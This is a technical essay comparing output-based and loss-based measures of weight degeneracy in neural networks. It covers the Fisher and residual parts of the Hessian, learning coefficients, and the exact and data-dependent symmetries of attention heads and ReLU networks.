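For a language model, the squared change in the scores can be large even when the KL divergence is zero. Adding 1 to all four scores in the textbook example multiplies each exponential, and their total, by e. The probabilities stay at 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, so the KL divergence is zero, but the squared change in the scores is 4. With a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, adding 1 to every score would give a squared change of 50,277.

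Real networks have this freedom in their last layer, which computes each score from its own row of weights. Adding the same numbers to every row shifts all scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Matveev and colleagues trained their digit classifiers with cross-entropy but measured the behavioural loss by squared error on the ten scores. The last layer of their widest network has 160 inputs and a constant term, so up to 161 directions that don't change any probability can count as relevant. These are few compared with the network's 152,970 weights, but KL divergence would not count them.

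Squared error on the scores also exaggerates changes to very unlikely tokens. For two tokens with equal scores, raising one score by 2 gives a KL divergence of 0.43 nats. If that token's score starts 10 below the other's, the same increase gives only 0.0002 nats. The squared error is 4 in both cases. A language model gives nearly all of its tokens a tiny probability at any one position, so most of the squared error would come from score changes that hardly affect the model's predictions.

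One can compute KL divergence from the original predictions to the changed ones, D(P‖Q), or in the other direction, D(Q‖P). Martens notes that both have the same second-order term, so they give the same Fisher matrix and are approximately equal for small changes. The table gives some values for two tokens.

| First token's probability, original | Changed | D(P‖Q) | D(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.00032 | 0.00032 |
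| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

In the third row, the changed network assigns almost no probability to the second token, which had a probability of about one half in the original. D(P‖Q) is large there and would grow without limit as the changed network's probability for that token fell to zero, while D(Q‖P) could never exceed ln 2, or 0.69. In the last row, the changed network assigns substantial probability to a token that had almost none in the original, and the two values trade places. D(P‖Q) is therefore better for checking whether a simplified network has lost some of the original's behaviour, and D(Q‖P) is better for checking whether it has acquired new behaviour. Reporting both takes little extra computation, since they use the same two lists of probabilities.

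A cruder test asks only whether the most probable token is still the same. In the textbook example, changing the probabilities to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 passes this test, although the KL divergence is 1.38 nats and the prediction has gone from uncertain to nearly certain. Changing them to 0.38, 0.39, 0.15 and 0.08 fails it, even though the divergence is only 0.009 nats. The test also can't distinguish flat directions from others, because a small enough change of weights never alters which token comes first unless two are exactly tied for first, so every direction would count as flat. The test is useful when a program always picks the top token and the other probabilities are not used. Even then, a small change can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and the choice of one token affects all the text after it.

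### Copied errors and noise

One objection to the behavioural loss is that it measures disagreement with the original network, so it rises when a change of weights corrects an error, just as it does when a change introduces one. In contrast, the learning coefficient is defined using a region of low training loss that has an upper limit on the loss but no lower one, so away from a minimum, a change that lowers the training loss always falls inside the region.

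The standard example is a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add two numbers a and b modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and worked out its method. The model turns each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combines them, so that the score of a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)). The five frequencies w that matter are multiples of 2π/113, so all five cosines peak when c is the correct answer, and they mostly cancel for other values of c.

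The network's scores also contain components outside the five key frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues wrote the scores as a sum of waves, which is always possible, and deleted those components, the loss fell by 70%, from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. Restricting the hidden units in a similar way lowered it by 77%, while deleting any one of the key frequencies raised it significantly. These experiments changed activations and scores, not weights. In another, they projected the hidden activations onto ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, which has the same effect as changing the weight matrix that reads those activations. This halved the loss. Removing those ten directions and keeping everything else raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

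Bushnaq and colleagues cite this network when they describe a trained network as an algorithm plus noise. They want to say that two such transformers implement the same function up to noise, even with their harmful parts in place, if the two would behave identically without those parts. The behavioural loss alone doesn't allow this because it is zero only when the two agree exactly, so Bushnaq and colleagues add a cut-off and ignore differences smaller than the noise.

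How well that works depends on the divergence. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the scores with a fitted sum of the five cosine terms, which explained 95% of the variance in the scores and reduced the loss to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. By squared error, the unexplained 5% is not negligible. A rough estimate of the KL divergence from the original predictions is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats, assuming that every pair has the average loss and treating the 112 wrong answers as one. The true figure may well be higher, since losses vary from pair to pair, but both versions give almost all of their probability to the correct answer. Almost any practical cut-off would count this as no change. In this network, then, the objection is a serious one for squared error on the scores but a very weak one for KL divergence.

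However, a cut-off by size can discard small components that the network uses. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) repeated the frequency analysis on other tasks. In modular addition, the frequencies outside the key set again had a negligible effect on the loss. In modular subtraction, removing several non-key frequencies in addition to the others increased the loss, so treating all non-key frequencies as noise would have discarded part of the network's method.

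There is also a case for keeping the errors. Nanda and colleagues found that their network first memorized its training pairs, up to about 1,400 passes through the data. It then built the method based on waves while still performing poorly on new pairs, and lost the memorized answers only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorized part as noise that hampers the general method. If a researcher removed that noise after 9,000 passes, the network might appear to add far better than the real one, which still fails on pairs it hasn't seen. The memorized part is needed to explain those failures, so a definition that discounted it because removing it lowers the loss would discard the explanation. But the behavioural loss accounts for the memorized part only if the dataset includes pairs on which it does harm, because the memorized answers and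 the general method agree on the training pairs.

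## When the two definitions agree and when they part

Deleting the unneeded frequencies from the addition network lowered its training loss but raised the behavioural loss. For any change of weights, the two losses differ by a term that depends on the gap between the original network's predictions and the data.

### The identity

Take one input, such as the opening of a sentence. Let q(i) be the frequency with which token i really comes next, p*(i) the original network's probability for it, and p(i) the changed network's. The average loss on this input is −Σ q(i) ln p*(i) before the change and −Σ q(i) ln p(i) after it, so the loss changes by

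Σ q(i) ln( p*(i) / p(i) ).

Writing q as p* + (q − p*) splits the sum in two:

loss change = Σ p*(i) ln( p*(i) / p(i) ) + Σ (q(i) − p*(i)) ln( p*(i) / p(i) ).

The first sum is the KL divergence from the original prediction to the changed one, and the second is the residual term. Averaging both sides over the inputs gives the same relation for a whole dataset. The relation is exact for changes of any size.

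The earlier two-token example, where the prediction moves from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, shows how much the data matter. The KL divergence is 0.193 nats in every row of the table below because it doesn't depend on q.

| True frequency of the first token | KL divergence | Residual term | Loss change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.277 | 0.470 |
| 0.8 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 0.661 | 0.193 | −0.193 | 0 |
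| 0.5 | 0.193 | −0.416 | −0.223 |

If the original network matches the data on every input, as in the row for 0.8, the residual term is zero and the rise in loss equals the behavioural loss for every change of weights. The two definitions of flatness then coincide, and so do the two learning coefficients. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory*, notes this equality for data distributions that some setting of the weights reproduces exactly. A network at a minimum of the loss may still fail to match the data, because even the best available weights may predict badly.

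In the row for 0.661, the loss is unchanged because both networks' predictions are 0.053 nats from the true frequencies. The original network overestimates the first token's probability and the changed one underestimates it. There is only one input, so better predictions on some inputs cannot be offsetting worse predictions on others.

Unchanged outputs, however, always mean an unchanged loss on the same inputs, because both sums vanish when p = p* on every input.

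This guarantee weakens considerably when the outputs change slightly rather than not at all. Suppose both tokens are equally frequent in the data and the model's probability for the first moves from 0.8 to 0.794. The KL divergence is 0.0001 nats, but the loss falls by 0.01, a hundred times as much. For small changes in the outputs, the KL divergence grows as the square of the change, while the residual term grows in proportion to it.

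The same happens with squared error. If y(x) is the correct output on x, expanding the square gives

loss change = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖² + (2/n) Σ (f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x))·(f_θ*(x) − y(x)),

where the first sum is the behavioural loss and the second is the residual term.

### The matching split of the Hessian

Differentiating the identity twice at θ* splits the Hessian in the same way. The KL part gives the Fisher matrix F. In the residual part only −ln p(i) depends on the changed weights, so its second derivative is Σ (p*(i) − q(i)) ∇² ln p(i). Now write z(i) for the score of token i. The softmax gives ln p(i) = z(i) − ln Σ e^z(j), where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The last part is the same for every i, and the numbers p*(i) − q(i) add up to zero, so it drops out. This leaves

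H = F + average over inputs of Σ (p*(i) − q(i)) ∇²z(i).

The residual part of the Hessian is thus the prediction error multiplied by the curvature of the scores. (The KL divergence has no slope at θ*, so the whole gradient of the loss also comes from the residual term.)

Researchers in optimization usually reach this split by starting with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the curvature the loss would have if the scores were linear in the weights. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) confirms that for softmax outputs and cross-entropy this matrix is exactly the Fisher matrix, F. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) writes out the split for a transformer and calls the residual part indefinite, meaning it can be positive along some directions and negative along others. F is never negative along any direction, so any negative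 curvature in H must come from the residual part. The Gauss–Newton matrix cannot capture that curvature, a limitation that *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) also points out.

*Beyond Semantic Priors* (2026) splits the Hessian in a similar-looking but different way, as the average over the real data of the loss gradient's outer product with itself, plus a remainder that reflects the mismatch between model and data. That average is the empirical Fisher that Martens warned about, not F. The remainders in the two splits both vanish when the network matches the data, but elsewhere they are different matrices, so the size of one is weak evidence about the size of the other.

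The residual part also vanishes if the scores are linear in the weights, however bad the predictions are. The scores are linear when only the weights in a language model's last layer change. Along any straight line in those weights, the curvature of the loss is the average variance of the changes in score, which is zero only if all the scores for each input change by the same amount. So if the loss is constant along such a line, the outputs are too. Finding a straight line along which the outputs change but the loss doesn't requires changing weights in earlier layers, where the scores are not linear in the weights. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) derives both parts of the Hessian exactly for a full transformer block, including attention and normalization.

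### The same loss with different outputs

Suppose a network with one weight t sees two equally frequent inputs, and the correct label is 1 on both. It gives that label a probability of 0.8e^(−t) on one input and 0.5e^t on the other. The average loss is

−½[ln 0.8 − t + ln 0.5 + t] = −½ ln 0.4 = 0.458,

which doesn't depend on t.

| t | Probability on one input | Probability on the other | Loss | Average KL from t = 0 |
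|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.458 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.724 | 0.553 | 0.458 | 0.011 |
| 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.458 | 0.208 |

In the bottom row, the network has swapped its two predictions. Its loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.21 nats. With two labels, each input contributes (dp/dt)²/(p(1 − p)) to the Fisher matrix, where p is the probability of label 1. At t = 0 this contribution is 4 for one input and 1 for the other, so their average, F, is 2.5. Since the curvature of the loss is zero, the residual part must be −2.5.

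This network can't lower its loss any further because changing its only weight raises the probability of the correct answer on one input and lowers it on the other. If it had a second weight that could raise both probabilities, it would not be at a minimum. In a large network, exact cancellation of this kind probably requires a special arrangement. Approximate cancellation requires a much less special one, and a loss-based definition with a cut-off would still count it as degeneracy.

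Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, study equal losses at separate points instead of along a line. The inputs in their example range from −2 to 2, and the correct output rises from 0 to 1, stays there, and falls back to 0. The model is a single S-shaped curve, σ(ax + b) with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which can follow the rise or the fall but not both. The best weights, calculated numerically, are a = 5.13, b = 7.71 and a = −5.13, b = 7.71. The two curves are mirror images with the same loss. At x = −2, where the correct output is 0, the first gives 0.07 and the second gives almost exactly 1.

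Nagayasu and Watanabe find that when two different functions are equally good, the average free energy gains a term −μ√n, where n is the number of data points and μ is a constant. For large n, this term is larger in magnitude than the usual λ ln n, where λ is the learning coefficient. The learning coefficient still describes the volume around each solution, but it no longer gives the main correction to the free energy.

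The condition of relatively finite variance rules out such cases. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls the relevant part of this condition "essential uniqueness", meaning that all the best settings of the weights give the same predictions. The paper tested an estimator of the coefficient against known values, on networks of up to 100 million weights with no nonlinear operations. The data came from networks of the same kind, so some setting of the weights matched the data in every test. Under these conditions the loss and the KL divergence agree, so the tests can't show how the estimator behaves when the two differ.

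Essential uniqueness alone doesn't bring the two definitions together either, as Watanabe's 2010 paper shows with a model that has one weight a. The data are points in a plane, scattered around the origin according to a normal distribution. The model predicts the same scatter around (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance of this centre from the origin is

a² + (a⁴ − a² + 1) = 1 + a⁴,

so the only best setting is a = 0, and the loss rises from there by a⁴/2. But the centre has moved sideways by a, which makes the KL divergence from the original prediction about a²/2. At a = 0.1 the loss has risen by 0.00005 and the divergence is 0.005. Near a = 0 the model moves almost on a circle around the data, changing its prediction while staying at nearly the same distance from the truth. Here too the usual theory fails. A Bayesian learner's loss differs from its limit by an amount of order n^(−2/3),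 in place of the usual 1/n.

### Nearly the same outputs with a higher loss

If the network can move only directly away from the data, the loss is the more sensitive of the two measures. Take a network whose output is θ² on its only input, with a correct output of −1. It can't produce negative numbers, so the best it can do is θ = 0. The squared error is

(θ² + 1)² = 1 + 2θ² + θ⁴,

which rises from its minimum by 2θ² + θ⁴. The behavioural loss is (θ² − 0)² = θ⁴. At θ = 0.1 the loss has risen by 0.0201 and the behavioural loss by 0.0001.

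The output doesn't change to first order at θ = 0, so the behavioural loss has zero curvature there. The training loss has curvature 4, which comes entirely from the residual part. Near θ = 0, the training loss grows as θ² and the behavioural loss as θ⁴, so their learning coefficients are ½ and ¼.

Cross-entropy gives the same result. Let the network give label 1 the probability σ(θ²), and let the correct label always be 0. The loss is then ln(1 + e^(θ²)), and the identity becomes

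loss change = KL divergence + θ²/2,

with a KL divergence of about θ⁴/8 near θ = 0. The coefficients are again ½ for the loss and ¼ for the divergence.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* describes KL divergence as a much stronger constraint on behaviour than loss, and its authors believe that using KL divergence makes the surrounding regions more compact. This fits the network with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, where every t passes a loss test, but is wrong for the network with output θ². With a cut-off of 0.0001 on each measure, θ can be as large as 0.1 under the behavioural loss but only 0.007 under the training loss.

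### Which learning coefficient is larger?

The behavioural loss can have a lower coefficient than the training loss, as the coefficients of ¼ for the behavioural loss and ½ for the training loss show. Bushnaq and colleagues state that its coefficient is always equal or higher, reasoning that zero behavioural loss is a stricter requirement than equal training loss. The requirement is stricter, but their conclusion does not follow from it.

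The argument compares the weights that pass when no change is allowed, but a learning coefficient depends on how fast the volume of passing weights shrinks as a positive cut-off approaches zero. The claimed ordering would require every weight setting with a behavioural loss below ε to raise the training loss by less than some fixed multiple of ε. In the network with output θ², a behavioural loss of ε corresponds to a rise in training loss of about 2√ε, which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε once ε is small enough.

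A weaker bound does hold. Let M be the squared error at θ*, and suppose θ* is a local minimum of it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the residual term is at most 2√(MB), where B is the behavioural loss. Wherever B is below ε, the training loss has therefore risen by less than

ε + 2√(Mε),

which for small ε is at most a constant times √ε. The region of low behavioural loss lies inside a region of training loss whose volume shrinks as ε^(λ/2), apart from logarithms, so

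λ_B ≥ λ/2,

where λ_B is the behavioural coefficient and λ the training-loss one. The network with output θ² reaches this limit exactly. A bound of the same form holds for KL divergence on a finite set of inputs, since the softmax gives every token a positive probability.

Watanabe's renormalizability condition implies the reverse of the ordering in the 2024 paper. He calls a problem renormalizable if, near the best weights, the rise in loss is at least some positive constant A times the KL divergence from the best prediction. Every setting of the weights that raises the loss by less than ε then has a divergence below ε/A, so the low-loss region fits inside the low-divergence region, which gives λ_B ≤ λ. Watanabe uses the condition to derive learning curves, not to compare the coefficients.

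| Model | Rise in loss | Divergence from the original | λ | λ_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities 0.8e^(−t) and 0.5e^t | 0 | about 1.25t² | 0 | ½ |
| Centre moving around the data | a⁴/2 | about a²/2 | ¼ | ½ |
| Any network that matches the data | equal to the divergence | equal to the rise in loss | λ | λ |
| Output θ², correct output −1 | 2θ² + θ⁴ | θ⁴ | ½ | ¼ |

Watanabe's condition holds whenever the best weights are unique and the Hessian there has only positive eigenvalues. The network with output θ² meets both requirements, so the ordering fails even at an ordinary minimum of the loss. The behavioural coefficient can exceed the loss-based one only where the condition does not hold. Bushnaq and colleagues were originally concerned about these cases, in which different functions have nearly the same loss.

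This doesn't undermine the behavioural loss as a definition, but it means that when the cut-off is very small, a researcher can't use 2λ, estimated from the training loss, as a lower bound on the effective parameter count. The safe lower bound is λ.

### How large is the residual term in language models?

The usual argument for neglecting the residual part of the Hessian is that a well-trained network makes small errors. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* makes this argument about the error on each token. The argument works for a network that assigns a probability near 1 to every correct answer, such as the addition network, but it fails for ordinary text. The language model with 67 million weights typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 15, so its error on that token is about 0.93, close to the maximum of 1.

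Cancellation gives a better reason. Suppose one token follows a certain phrase 80% of the time and another follows it 20% of the time, and the network predicts exactly that. Each occurrence of the phrase produces an error of −0.2 or 0.8 for the first token, and these errors average to 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The average depends only on the gap between the predictions and the true frequencies. The cancellation is incomplete on a finite training set because most long stretches of text occur only once.

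The cross-entropy loss is the unavoidable uncertainty of the text plus the average KL divergence from the true frequencies to the network's predictions, and only the total can be measured. Larger models reach lower losses on the same text, so the divergence can't be zero for the smaller ones. Even a small divergence allows a substantial residual term. By Pinsker's inequality, a network with an average divergence of 0.1 nats could put up to 22% of its probability on the wrong tokens.

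*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) measured the residual part as a fraction of the whole Hessian in small networks trained on digit images. The fraction fell sharply during training and then levelled off, and it was larger in deeper networks. One would expect the fraction to fall as predictions improve. The result for depth is less reassuring for language models, which have many layers, though extrapolating from small digit classifiers is risky.

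The residual fraction is also a poor measure for questions about degeneracy. It compares the overall sizes of two matrices, which a few large eigenvalues dominate. *DOME* (2025) reports that earlier studies of classifiers closely linked the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian to the Fisher part. Suppose F has eigenvalues 100 and 0, and the residual part adds 0 and 1 along the same directions. The residual part makes up only 1% of the Hessian's size, but it supplies all the curvature in the direction where F is flat. When the residual fraction is small, the two definitions agree about the steepest directions but may still disagree about the flat ones.

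For language models, the evidence is mostly indirect. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 150 million weights, excluding token embedding and output weights, on three billion tokens. They saved the model after each tenth of training, continued from each saved point on a simplified problem, and checked whether the loss fell as it did in the real run. One simplification made the scores linear in the weights, which removes their curvature and with it the residual part of the Hessian. Another also replaced the loss with a quadratic whose curvature is the Gauss–Newton matrix. Both kept the true gradient at the starting point.

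When started halfway through training with a batch size of 64, the linear version predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for only 1% of the total training budget, and the quadratic version failed almost immediately. When started 90% of the way through, the linear version held for 10% of the budget, the longest period tested, and the quadratic version held for 8.4%. This is good evidence that the curvature of the scores has little effect on the loss along the optimizer's path late in training. The results provide no evidence about directions in which training hardly moves the weights, which include many of the flat ones.

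Meterez and colleagues chose the Gauss–Newton matrix because a quadratic function with negative curvature has no lowest point. They compare its eigenvalues with those of the full Hessian but leave a detailed study of the omitted term to future work. They also mention that Cai and colleagues, who studied language models with up to 1.7 billion weights, added a penalty that raises the negative eigenvalues to zero. In any direction where the Hessian has negative curvature, the residual term outweighs the Fisher part. Because F can't be negative, the residual term must contribute −c or lower wherever the Hessian's curvature is −c.

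A direct comparison would compute the curvature of the loss and of the KL divergence along the same directions and subtract one from the other. No published work seems to have done this for the flat directions of a large language model. The amount of computation required is no longer the main obstacle. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) probed the full Hessian of language models with up to 100 billion weights, using two gradient computations for each direction. Numerical precision may be a bigger problem. Granziol and Juarev estimate that such a probe typically has an error of about 0.00001 with 32-bit numbers and about 0.01 with the 16-bit format common in training. An error of 0.01 could easily hide the curvature along a nearly flat direction.

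## Weight changes that alter no output at all, and those that alter none on the data

Some flat directions follow from a network's design and can be found without measuring curvature. They belong to the exact symmetries, which are weight changes that leave the output the same on every possible input. Other weight changes leave the output the same on a particular set of inputs, such as the training set, but alter it elsewhere. Finding these data-dependent degeneracies requires both the trained weights and the data.

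### Swapping and rescaling neurons

The simplest exact symmetry swaps two neurons in the same layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights. The next layer then adds up the same contributions in a different order, so the output does not change. Each of the four layers in Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model has a block of 3,072 neurons, and the number of ways to order the neurons in one block has more than 9,000 digits.

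Swapping two neurons jumps from one point in weight space to another, so it doesn't produce a flat direction. For example, two neurons can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. One neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, and the other's are both −1. Swapping them leaves the function unchanged, but at the midpoint between the two weight settings, every weight is zero, so the output is always zero.

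Multiplying a hidden ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). Since c can vary continuously, each hidden ReLU neuron gives one direction in which the weights can move without changing the output.

Other nonlinearities allow less freedom, as the table of symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* shows. For tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, one can only flip the signs of both sets of weights, which is another jump. The small language model uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. GELU has no rescaling freedom because doubling its input does not simply double its output. GELU(1) is 0.84, but GELU(2) is 1.95 rather than 1.68.

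### Attention heads

Most of the exact freedom in that model is in its attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. At each position a head reads a vector of 768 numbers, and its value matrix W_V turns this into a shorter vector of 128. The head takes a weighted average of the short vectors over positions, and its output matrix W_O turns the result back into 768 numbers. Averaging is linear, so these two matrices affect the output only through their product. For any invertible 128 × 128 matrix C,

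(W_O C⁻¹)(C W_V) = W_O W_V.

As in Lakkapragada's matrix products, there is one free direction for each entry of the inserted matrix, provided that W_V has full rank. That makes 128² = 16,384 directions per head, one-twelfth of the weights in the two matrices. With 4 layers of 6 heads, the model has

24 × 128² = 393,216

free directions of this kind, about 1.4% of its 28 million non-embedding weights.

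Two further matrices, W_Q and W_K, produce the query and key vectors that determine how much weight each position gets in the average. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) finds the same D² free directions in their product for a head of width D. The small model has far fewer because it uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits the 128 numbers into 64 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position. If x and y are the vectors at two positions a distance τ apart, the score for that pair is

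xᵀ W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K y,

where R(τ) is the rotation. Replacing W_K by MW_K and W_Qᵀ by W_QᵀM⁻¹ puts M⁻¹R(τ)M in the middle. This equals R(τ) at every distance only if M commutes with all the rotations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that, when the pairs rotate at different speeds, M can only turn and stretch each pair separately. That takes two numbers per pair, or 128 per head and 3,072 in the whole model.

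Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that, for all but a negligible set of weights, these matrices and reorderings of the heads account for every exact symmetry of an attention layer with RoPE. Grouped-query attention has fewer free directions because several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that these heads must also share the inserted matrix. If the six heads in each layer of the small model shared two value matrices, the number of free value–output directions would fall from 393,216 to 131,072.

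Some freedom can also span the whole network. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, describes a joint rotation of the vector of 768 numbers that all layers read from and add to. The model's normalization, RMSNorm, divides this vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotation doesn't change that size, so one can rotate the vector and compensate in every matrix that uses it. Rotations in 768 dimensions have 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 degrees of freedom. If the normalization has no learned scaling factors, adding these to the attention freedoms gives about 691,000 directions, or 1% of the 67 million weights.

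Exact symmetries preserve every output, so they count as degeneracies under both loss-based and output-based definitions. The two definitions can differ only on other weight changes. Researchers can easily remove the largest of these symmetries by studying the product W_O W_V instead of the separate matrices.

### Functional dimension

A network's design may not reveal all the ways its weights can change without altering any output. To count these, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues take a finite set of inputs and find how many of the output gradients are linearly independent (*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, 2022). They call this number the batch functional dimension. It equals the rank of H_B, the curvature matrix of the behavioural loss, on the same inputs. The functional dimension is the largest batch functional dimension over all finite sets of inputs.

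Subtracting the functional dimension from the number of weights gives the number of directions that are flat on every input. Subtracting the batch functional dimension from the functional dimension gives the number of further directions that are flat, to first order, only on the chosen inputs.

Grigsby and colleagues illustrate the functional dimension with a network of seven weights,

ReLU( e ReLU(ax + b) + f ReLU(cx + d) + g ).

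Let d = −1 and the other six weights be 1. The output is 1 up to x = −1, then rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and with slope 2 after that. Five numbers describe such a curve (the positions of two bends, two slopes and a height), so the functional dimension is 5. The two free directions are the rescalings of the two hidden neurons.

Now let c = f = 1 and let the other five weights be −1. The output is zero up to x = 2 and x − 2 beyond it. Two numbers describe this curve, so five of the seven directions in weight space are free. Three of these change only the weights of the first hidden neuron, which fires only where the final ReLU outputs zero anyway. The number of directions that leave the output exactly unchanged therefore depends on the values of the weights as well as the network's design.

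A setting of the weights is identifiable if the network's function determines it up to swaps and rescalings of neurons. Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that ReLU networks whose layers never widen have a region of identifiable settings. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved the same for networks with no layer narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended the result to every ReLU network whose input and hidden layers have at least two units. The functional dimension of such an architecture, defined as the maximum over all weight settings, is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, so in that region rescaling is the only continuous way to change the weights without changing the function.

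These theorems prove that the region exists, but not that training ends there. Grillo and Montúfar also construct a region of weights with additional freedom in which every neuron is needed, so removing unnecessary neurons doesn't always remove the redundancy.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick estimated how common the extra freedom is by drawing 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures. The table gives the share of settings that reached the maximum functional dimension. They treat reaching this maximum as a sign that a network has no hidden symmetries.

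| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Their method can underestimate the dimension but can't overestimate it, so the true shares may be higher. They also used tiny, untrained networks and left the effect of training to future work. Still, most of the deeper networks in these experiments seem to have allowed weight changes other than rescaling that altered no output at all.

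Hidden symmetries can arise when no input can switch on a neuron, or when a layer's activations always lie in a subspace. Either condition can also hold on the training set but not on every input, and the resulting freedom to change the weights then depends on the data.

### Three kinds of freedom on the data

Bushnaq and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on degeneracy, derive three kinds of data-dependent freedom for fully connected networks. Take one weight matrix W, which multiplies a vector f(x) of m activations to give p(x) = Wf(x), a vector of n numbers. By the chain rule, the gradient of output yₖ with respect to the weight from activation j to unit i is

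∂yₖ/∂W_ij = (∂yₖ/∂p_i) fⱼ.

The second factor is the activation that the weight reads, and the first is the sensitivity of the output to the number it feeds.

If the activations on the training set span fewer than m dimensions, there is a nonzero vector c with c·f(x) = 0 on every training input. Adding any multiple of c to a row of W leaves p(x) unchanged on those inputs, because it adds only a multiple of c·f(x). Since W has n rows, each missing dimension gives n directions in which the weights can move any distance without changing p(x) on the training set. The same change can alter p(x) on an input whose activation has a component along c, though weight decay, which shrinks unused weights during training, may limit the effect.

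This freedom is greatest when the dataset is a single input. One vector of 768 activations spans one dimension, leaving 767 in which the data has no component. A matrix that maps this vector to 3,072 numbers can therefore change in 767 × 3,072 independent directions, 99.9% of the total, without altering its output. Parameter decomposition relies on this. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their language model, they counted a piece as unneeded on an input if removing it left the output for that input the same. This happens when the piece responds only to directions in which the activations have no component.

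The output gradients with respect to p can also span fewer dimensions than p has. Suppose a fixed list c satisfies Σ c_i ∂yₖ/∂p_i = 0 for every output on every training input. For any list v, adding c_i vⱼ to each weight W_ij moves p(x) along c, so the outputs don't change to first order. Since v has m entries, each missing dimension gives m zero eigenvalues of H_B. The simplest case is a ReLU neuron that is off throughout the training set. Its m incoming weights can change freely as long as it stays off on that set, but the outputs may change on other inputs that switch it on.

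These m directions aren't always truly free, as Bushnaq and colleagues note, because zero curvature doesn't rule out higher-order changes.

The paper also claims that a missing gradient dimension between two later layers always produces one in every earlier layer. This is true if the layers in between are linear and equally wide, but not in general. For example, suppose the output is h₁ = ReLU(p₁) + ReLU(p₂), and a second unit h₂ has no effect on it. The gradient with respect to (h₁, h₂) is always (1, 0), so one dimension is missing. But if one training input makes only p₁ positive and another makes only p₂ positive, the gradients with respect to (p₁, p₂) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no dimension is missing there.

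The last kind of freedom comes from ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same training inputs. Let r(x) be 1 when a group of s such neurons is on and 0 when it is off. The group contributes

r(x) W_out W_in f(x)

to the next layer, where W_in and W_out contain the group's incoming and outgoing weights. As in an attention head, one can insert an invertible s × s matrix C between them, which gives s² free directions. Of these, s are ordinary rescalings and exact, so the data-dependent part is s² − s, or two directions for a pair of neurons.

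However, the change must not switch any neuron on or off on a training input. Bushnaq and colleagues ensure this by allowing no negative entries in C. On a finite dataset, small enough negative entries are also safe, unless a neuron's input is exactly zero on some training input. If the inputs to the group span only r dimensions, with r less than s, some of the s² directions are already among those from missing activations, and only r² are new.

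The table gives a small example of each kind. In every row, the original and changed networks give the same outputs on all the training inputs but different outputs on the new input.

| Condition on the training set | Free directions | Original | Changed | Training inputs | New input | Original and changed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations lack a dimension | n | x₁ + x₂ | 6x₁ − 4x₂ | any with x₁ = x₂ | (1, 0) | 1 and 6 |
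| Output gradients lack a dimension | up to m | ReLU(x − 5) | ReLU(2x − 8) | 0 to 3 | 6 | 1 and 4 |
| s neurons fire together | s², including s rescalings | ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) | ReLU(2x − 0.5) | −1, 1, 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.1 |

In the last row, C adds the second neuron's input to the first neuron's, and the compensating change reduces the second neuron's outgoing weight to zero. On the training inputs, the merged neuron produces the same output as the original two did together. At x = 0.3, only the first of the original neurons is on, so the merged neuron gives a different output.

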